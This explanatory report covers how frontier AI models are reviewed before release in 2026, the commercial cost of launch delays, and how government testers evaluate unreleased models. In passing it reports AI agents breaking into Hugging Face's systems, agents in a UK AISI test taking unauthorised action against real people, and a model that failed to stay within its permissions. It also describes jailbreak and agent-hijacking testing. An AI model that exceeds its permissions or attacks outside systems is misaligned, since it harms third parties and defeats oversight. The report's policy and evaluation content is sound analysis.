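# Fast AI releases and national security review of advanced models

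## Which models are reviewed, by whom and at what point before release

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and often replace them within months. Governments want to examine these models before release because a model that writes good software can also help someone break into it. In the United States, these reviews have so far been mostly voluntary. A small centre in the Commerce Department has had testing agreements with developers since 2024, and Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the models strongest at hacking. The British government also runs a testing body.

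In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a new model ready for sale, GPT-5.6 Sol. It charges by the token, a fragment of a word: 5 dollars for a million tokens that a customer sends in and 30 dollars for a million that the model produces. A model priced this way earns very little until large numbers of customers can reach it. In OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the announcement of 26 June, the company nevertheless opened the model only to a small group of partners, because the US government had asked it to. It planned a general release, the point at which any customer can use a model, for the following weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 companies. OpenAI had by then been showing the model to officials for a month. According to Axios it had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but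 not that the government would approve each customer. (OpenAI's own wording is milder: it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.)

OpenAI objected that a process like this keeps the model from people who defend computer systems as well as from paying customers, so delay also harms security. When OpenAI tested Sol on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded in the same announcement that such tests cannot capture every way someone might use the model or combine it with other tools, which is part of the case for outside review.

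### The stages of a release

A frontier model goes through roughly five stages: training, use inside the company, testing by outsiders, use by selected partners, and general release. The stages overlap, and developers divide them differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses three stages (research, internal deployment, and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

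During training, the developer tests successive versions of the model while only researchers have access to it. OpenAI keeps its models at this stage in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without live internet access. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then rebuilt its sandboxes.

Next, employees start to use the model for ordinary work. This can begin weeks before launch, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes checks specific to this stage. Astra had to pass an evaluation of whether it stays within its instructions before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before it became more widely available inside the company.

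Outside testers usually begin pre-deployment evaluation around this time, testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards work before general release. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse dangerous requests or block its answers to them.

The developer then releases the model in stages, giving it to selected users first and widening access in steps. The steps were short for Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, so some of a model's abilities may stay restricted even after a general release.

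Government access can come at several of these points. Executive Order 14409, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts it early. While a model is still under development, the developer may ask officials whether it is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that receive a model early, usually to find and repair security flaws, and officials may help choose them.

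Press accounts often describe the 30 days as the period just before public release, as does *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), a Manila Times report that ChinaTechNews reposted. Under the order's wording, however, the government's access window comes before partners get access. A developer that grants the full 30 days and then gives its partners two weeks would therefore release the model to the public about six weeks after government access began.

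The Commerce Department's testing agreements also cover tests after launch. Internal use has the least provision for review. A developer can involve officials that early, but the order does not call for this before the company's own staff start using a model.

### What counts as a national security risk

The current policy focuses mainly on cyberattacks. The concern is that a model could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks faster than was possible before, or enable less skilled people to do so. OpenAI's internal rules set a top level for this ability, called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

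An older concern than cybersecurity is that a model might give a would-be attacker missing expertise in biological or chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* lists both kinds of weapon, along with cybersecurity, among the risks the Commerce Department's centre tests models for. The threshold in the executive order, however, covers only cyber capability. A model with worrying knowledge of pathogens but only ordinary hacking skills would fall outside the order, and the government would see it before launch only under a testing agreement.

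A third risk is theft of the model. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. The order lists theft by adversaries as a concern. OpenAI encrypts the stored versions of Astra. Early access adds somewhat to the risk because more people and machines come into contact with an unreleased model, so the order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. A legal analysis on Mondaq advises developers to check whether the protection for their weights and trade secrets is adequate before they take part.

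### Who does the reviewing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI and reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. CAISI cannot compel developers to submit models, and it has no permanent basis in law. The administration renamed it again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026).

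The executive order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), a military agency that conducts electronic espionage and defends government networks. Its director decides which models cross the classified threshold. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer cannot opt out of this assessment and may not learn of it. The NSA can designate a model as having crossed the threshold, but the order gives it no power to demand access or delay a release.

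The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. It can issue binding instructions to civilian federal agencies about their own systems, but the order gives it no such authority over AI developers. Under the order, CISA only helps design the framework and has input into the NSA's decisions.

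The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cybersecurity policy. The order calls for the director to be consulted on the threshold and the framework. ONCD can press agencies and companies to cooperate, but the order gives it no power to impose a test on a developer.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models from American companies and likewise depends on their consent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists UK AISI as an outside evaluator of whether Astra behaves as OpenAI intends and whether monitors can detect when it does not.

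None of these bodies has a general power to keep a model off the market. The Commerce Department has a stronger tool in export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

### How Mythos Preview changed the administration's position

President Trump's administration came to office opposed to this kind of oversight. The administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that suited it.

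On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before models with similar abilities became common.

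*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's technical abilities. In one experiment, models were asked to turn flaws in the Firefox browser, since repaired, into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. In another experiment, models were run on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while the two earlier models took control of none. Engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way into a system and had a working attack by morning. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings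 cost less than 20,000 dollars in total.

Anthropic reported these figures about its own product, and outsiders could check few of them at the time because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired and the company withheld the details. The count of severe flaws also relies on the model's own ratings. Human contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. This supports the ratings reasonably well, but the total is still an extrapolation.

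The White House could not easily treat the announcement as one company's affair. The affected software runs banks, hospitals and the government itself, and in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Gold (2026) described alarm among governments, banks and utilities in the following weeks. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and that the skill had come with general progress in coding and reasoning. Other developers could therefore expect their models to gain the same skill, and they might not hold those models back. OpenAI announced its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, soon afterwards.

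Relations with Anthropic probably added to the discomfort. Anthropic had briefed senior officials about Mythos Preview but had decided alone who would receive the model. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and the two sides were in court.

By early May the White House was discussing a government review of new models, possibly a mandatory one. The order of 2 June was weaker. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days, and Mondaq interprets the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation camps. The order's opening section still rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and a later clause bars reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing. The order does not mention Mythos, but reporters and lawyers broadly agree that the two are linked.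 *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach.

### Main events, 2024 to December 2026

- 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign the first testing agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations.
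- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company takes both offline for more than two weeks.
- Early August 2026: The White House finalises the voluntary testing framework, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.
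- 8 November 2026: PBS News reports that staff at the renamed CAISI answer informally to a White House office.

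## What a delayed launch costs a developer

A developer that postpones a launch, whether for a government review or for its own safety work, loses some of the time in which its model is the best on sale. That time has shrunk. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

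A two-week delay uses up 29 per cent of a typical 49-day lead. A delay of 30 days, the longest access window under the executive order, uses up 61 per cent. A developer that waited 90 days, the period in earlier drafts of the order, would launch about six weeks after the lead had ended.

These percentages hold only if the full review period is added to the developer's schedule and rivals don't change their launch dates. But a review can overlap with work the developer would do anyway. If a company runs its two weeks of final tests during a 30-day government review, the review adds only 16 days, or a third of the median lead.

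Cheaper or foreign competitors take longer to catch up. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The table shows how much of each lead a delay would use up, counting a month as 30 days.

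| Delay | Median time at the top of the index (49 days) | Lead of closed over open-weight models (4 months) | Lead of US over Chinese models (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 12% | 7% |
| 30 days | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 184% | 75% | 43% |

Market share also depends on more than a lead on the index. Customers consider price, reliability and how well a model fits their existing software, and many tasks do not need the best model. Vercel, which hosts web applications, reported that open models processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in revenue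 and business customers during 2026. First place on the index kept changing over the same period.

New models matter for sales. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. This figure probably overstates how much any one launch adds to sales, because many customers who move to the newest version would have kept paying for the previous one.

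### A simple cost formula

The cost of a delay has two main parts:

Cost of delay = (extra revenue per day × days of delay) + value of customers lost for good

"Extra revenue" here means what the developer would earn with the new model minus what it earns without it. Using the company's whole daily revenue would greatly overstate the cost, because the older models stay on sale.

Anthropic makes a convenient example because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It had revenue of 16.96 billion dollars in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which comes to about 184 million a day. The example needs three assumptions, none of which comes from Anthropic:

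- The new model would raise daily revenue by 10 per cent, or 18.4 million dollars.
- The launch slips by 30 days.
- Customers who bring in 1 per cent of revenue leave because of the delay and stay away for a year. At the third-quarter rate, they would have spent 678 million dollars in that time.

The missed revenue is then 553 million dollars and the lost customers cost another 678 million, a total of about 1.23 billion. This is just under 2 per cent of a year's revenue and about twice the operating loss of 567 million that Anthropic reported for the quarter.

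The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent. Revenue growth offers one way to make a high estimate. Anthropic earned about 57 million dollars a day more in the third quarter than in the second. If new models had caused all of that increase, a 30-day delay would cost 1.72 billion dollars, not counting the loss of any customers. The true figure is almost certainly lower, because existing customers were also finding more uses for the models they had.

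Computing costs help explain why missed revenue hurts, although they do not belong in the formula. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity. It must pay for much of this capacity whether or not a model launches on time. A delay therefore reduces income without reducing costs much, although the company can use some idle chips to train or test other models.

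### Deferred and lost revenue

Some of the missed revenue arrives later. A bank that wants to rewrite its old software with the new model may wait a month and then spend the full amount. A company that needs a program this week will use an older model or a rival's, and it will not pay for the same work again when the new model appears. (Accountants use "deferred revenue" for something else, money a company has received for services it has yet to deliver.)

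Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) explained that Anthropic charges most customers by how much they use its models. This suggests that much of the missed revenue would never be recovered, since customers do each day's work with whichever model is available. If half of the extra spending came back after the launch, the missed revenue in the example would fall from $553 million to about $277 million.

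A delayed model might launch at a lower price. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, a model sold for everyday work. That was less than half what it charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

The value of lost customers is harder to estimate. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) points out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending at any time. Five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue, so losing one could matter more than the missed month. But customers without contracts can also come back, and a rival's customers are just as free to switch when the next model takes the lead.

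Losing a customer for good costs a developer more when customers' spending is growing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention rate was about 900 per cent. For every 100 dollars a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about 900, even after accounting for those who had left. A customer who switches to a rival early may take several years of rising spending with them.

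Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what falling behind costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to about 45 per cent in the third, and that the company went from an operating profit to a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the prospectus, attributes much of the slowdown to models that customers liked less and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also mentions claims that use drops in the summer. The slowdown looks smaller in dollars, since Anthropic added about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. A few months with weaker models seem to have slowed its growth without driving away many existing customers.

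### Why delaying alone costs more

The formula treats one company in isolation. In reality, the cost also depends on what its rivals do.

Suppose two developers of equal size face the figures in the example. If one delays alone, it loses 1.23 billion dollars, and its rival gains customers worth 678 million. If both delay, no customers move and each loses at most 553 million. Suppose also that each delay benefits both companies equally, for instance because fewer attacks with AI lead to fewer lawsuits and less demand for strict laws. If that benefit is worth less than 1.23 billion dollars to each company, each does better by launching on time, whatever the other does. But if both delay, each company benefits from two delays, so a joint delay is better for both if the benefit of each delay is worth more than 277 million. If the benefit is between these two amounts, companies that decide separately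 will launch on time even though both would prefer a joint delay.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked at what makes cooperation on safety likelier in such situations. They identified five conditions:

- High trust: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
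- Low advantage: a company that breaks ranks does not gain much.
- Shared downside: all of them lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

In the example, the exposure is $1.23 billion and the advantage is $678 million. A government could reduce both by asking every developer for the same delay, since customers would then have no better model to switch to. It could also offer contracts only to companies that took part.

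Askell and colleagues assume that companies respond to these gains and losses, some of which rest on misunderstandings. They recommend correcting an unwarranted focus on relative gains, in which a company tries to beat its rival when both could be better off. This may be difficult in the current market, because part of a developer's revenue depends on having a better model than its rival, so its concern with relative position is at least partly justified.

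*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a harsher model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, but the less of it the winner has done, the more likely a disaster is. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

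*Racing to the precipice* also reports a surprising result: the danger rises the more the teams know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut safety work. This is consistent with Askell and colleagues, whose condition of trust concerns what companies know about each other's intentions rather than capabilities. The result suggests that a government tester should keep a developer's results from its rivals.

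The harsher result assumes that the first powerful AI changes the world, so that coming second is worth little. This has not been true of frontier model sales so far. The company in second place still earns billions and often retakes the lead within months. Because the contest repeats, a company can also respond if a rival breaks an informal agreement, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single race. The assumption would become more realistic if a company could use each model to build the next one faster than its rivals could follow.

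If all American developers delayed their launches by 30 days, they would keep their positions relative to each other but lose about 14 per cent of their average lead over Chinese developers. Some company leaders have nevertheless called for the industry to slow down together.

### Evidence of commercial pressure

The clearest sign of the pressure is a change in Anthropic's rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

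This roughly matches the two-company example. A developer can wait without losing many customers if it has a large lead, but not if its rival is only weeks behind. Since the median lead on Epoch's index lasts seven weeks, the condition for a pause may rarely be met, and a company would be least likely to pause when the race is closest. The change concerns pauses in development, which are more drastic than a 30-day wait before launch, so it does not show that Anthropic would refuse a short review.

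Anthropic gave investors the same reasoning in its prospectus, acknowledging that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions, Yeni Şafak reported. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

The stock market is a second source of pressure. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars in its November share sale, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors' estimates of its value had fallen from about 2 trillion dollars in August to 1.5 trillion in October as growth slowed, although technology shares in general were also falling. A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and a launch that slips into the next quarter will show up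 in them. OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to list its own shares.

Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh their financial interests against its stated public purpose. Its founders also hold 50.1 per cent of the general voting power, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a separate trust can generally elect most of the board. Chief executive Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

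The company could also afford to wait. It had about $132 billion in cash and similar investments at the end of June, roughly a hundred times the cost of the delay in the example. Its reluctance to pause alone therefore seems to come more from fear of losing its position than from a lack of money.

Some employees doubt that such promises will hold. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the models told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Her sources were anonymous, and their accounts do not show how many employees hold this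 view. Both companies pointed to steps that could slow them down. OpenAI cited new safety requirements, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model while it improved security.

### Delays that developers chose

OpenAI paused some of its own work in the second half of 2026, which does not fit a simple race. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level for hacking ability. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. This training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed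 on hold until 28 August.

These steps took time that OpenAI could have used to develop its next models. OpenAI took them after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. By then it had strong reasons to act, because a second incident could have harmed its reputation and led to tougher laws. The August pauses therefore show that a developer will accept a delay once the risks of going ahead have become obvious, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do before anything has gone wrong.

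OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. The company had planned to launch the finished flagship in October, but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI did sell a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, which will have limited the loss.

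While the launch was delayed, competitors moved ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook the older GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and passed it on an overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra (Playtech, *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*, 2026). Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra than they would have with an October launch. This delay is similar in length to the government's 30-day window.

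The new model scored 62 points on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, so OpenAI did not regain first place. It competed on price instead, charging 20 per cent less per token than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the new model beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional tasks at about a twentieth of the cost, but the comparison left out nine tasks on which Anthropic's system had switched to a substitute model. It is impossible to say how much of this OpenAI would have avoided by releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The shelving seems to have set the company back by part of an autumn, and it was able to compete again within weeks.

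The delay did not make the product less dangerous either. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking, and it was the company's first public model rated High for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters, which mainly block dangerous requests from customers. GPT-6.1 Astra had a different problem, failing to respect its own limits, and fixing that depends more on training and monitoring.

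### What a developer gains from an unreleased model

A model can be useful to its developer before anyone else can buy it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. His team had become so much more productive that it brought some of its plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026) collected this and other evidence in the newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead*. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. As the essay points out, this does not mean research was going 3.1 times as fast, and Sottiaux was praising his own company's product.

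The cost formula should therefore subtract the value to the developer of exclusive use of the model during the delay. After launch the developer can still use the model, but so can its rivals. Meta, for example, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. If exclusive use of a new model were worth $5 million a day to Anthropic, a 30-day delay would cost it $150 million less than in the example above.

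A developer still gets this benefit if a review only postpones the launch, as the 30-day window does, because its employees can keep using the model. OpenAI's August restrictions also covered internal work and training, so they reduced the benefit as well as postponing sales. Restrictions like these hurt a developer more than a postponed launch does, but they also do more to address the risks inside the company.

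A developer can keep improving its models after postponing a launch, and that work carries risks. Anthropic told investors that using AI for its own research could improve its models' capabilities faster than it could develop matching safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Some people at the companies and in the wider research community have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer that did this could keep using its models to improve them, while a government that relied on pre-release reviews might have no launch to review.

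## How government evaluators test an unreleased model

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over, so every test begins with an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), these agreements give CAISI access to each company's major new models before and after public release. CAISI also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements are memorandums of understanding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding.

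Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers with agreements to at least five. By then, the Commerce Department had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A department spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships were continuing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

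The 2024 announcement was about safety research and ways to reduce risk, but the purpose had shifted somewhat by May 2026. NIST's announcement that month, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, puts national security first and adds that the agreements should help the government understand where the United States stands in international competition. It also provides for tests in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement did not mention.

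### What each side provides

*US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the administration did not disclose the terms of the new agreements or any controls it might impose after a bad result. The fullest public outline of such agreements is a set of March slides by NIST (2026), which predates the newest ones. Under the kind of memorandum the slides outline, CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after launch and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. The waiver lets testers attack the model's safeguards and search it for security flaws, which ordinary customers may not do.

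CAISI shares its results confidentially with the developer so that the company can improve its safeguards. Confidentiality protects the developer more from rivals and the press than from the rest of the government, because CAISI's stated goals include passing findings to other national security agencies "for use in their mission space". One of those agencies is the NSA, so a company that submits a model may also be informing an intelligence agency about a tool the agency could use.

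The public descriptions of CAISI's agreements with developers contain no pass mark, no minimum testing time and no duty to fix a flaw or delay release until it is fixed. If CAISI found something alarming the day before a launch, the developer could launch anyway, and officials would have to persuade it to wait or use a power outside the agreement. CAISI's tests are separate from the classified cyber threshold that the NSA applies under the executive order.

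### From access to feedback

No public account follows one evaluation from start to finish, but the accounts of several tests fit together into a common sequence.

The developer first gives the testers a near-final version of the model, usually for a limited period. These versions can be awkward to test. The version of OpenAI's o1 that CAISI and UK AISI examined in late 2024 had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the testers changed their instructions to the model and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They made no claims about any other version of o1.

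Developers may give evaluators much more than the model itself. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and its detailed rules on which requests to refuse. With this information, testers could concentrate on likely weak points.

Testers need the model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose a model answers 5 out of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens. It may be unable to answer the rest, or its safeguards may be blocking the answers. If a version without safeguards answers 80 of the same questions, the safeguards are blocking most of what the model can answer. Testers who saw only the version with safeguards could underestimate how dangerous the model would be if someone stole its weights.

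Testers also attack the guarded version, because testing the unguarded version doesn't reveal what a customer could extract from the product. They use jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic gave testers a range of versions between the two, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The unprotected versions also helped testers score how harmful an answer was.

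OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help in 2025. It switched off selected protections, let the testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A successful attack under these conditions shows that a weakness exists, but real attackers have none of these advantages and would often find the weakness much harder to discover.

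Once they have access, the evaluators divide the work by domain. For the 2024 tests these were hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and for one model also the strength of its safeguards. The testers used four methods:

- Questions with known answers, usually graded by another model and checked by a person.
- Tasks in a virtual environment, where the model worked through a problem step by step with software tools.
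- Observation by a scientific expert, who watched the model work and judged its abilities.
- Red-teaming, in which specialists tried to get past the safeguards.

CAISI has since added tests of agents, models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It built a copy of an office software suite, with thousands of artificial files, to study agent hijacking, in which an agent follows hostile instructions in material it reads. Another CAISI system generates attacks automatically and keeps improving the ones that work, because fixed tests often make a model look more secure than it is against an attacker who adapts.

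Evaluators can run some tests in classified environments. NIST has not described these tests, and their results are not public. Evaluators probably use these environments because a realistic question about a nuclear weapon, or about how a foreign intelligence service breaks into networks, can itself reveal secrets. They can ask such questions only on systems cleared to hold the answers.

CAISI relies on other agencies for some of this expertise. It chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the government formed in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, including the NSA, among the first members, along with the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department brought in ten national laboratories, including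 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members develop new tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. For o1, specialists from the NSA and CISA helped with the hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

Finally, the testers report to the developer, which they did before release in both 2024 tests. Later cooperation involved more back-and-forth. UK AISI would attack a prototype of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week. Anthropic had daily contact with its government testers during critical phases.

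Testing a model without its safeguards is risky, so a government that asks for such models needs facilities secure enough to contain them. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. During one such test in July 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI, whose models were involved, as was Anthropic's Mythos 5. IT Brief UK reported that the institute then tightened its rules on internet access and added live monitoring to stop agents that go beyond the scope of a test.

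### The joint tests of 2024

In 2024, CAISI and UK AISI published joint evaluations of o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They released a summary and a full technical report for each. Both models are long out of date, but no later American test of an unreleased model is as well documented.

The evaluators compared each model with others already available. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and from the o1 summary.

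| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

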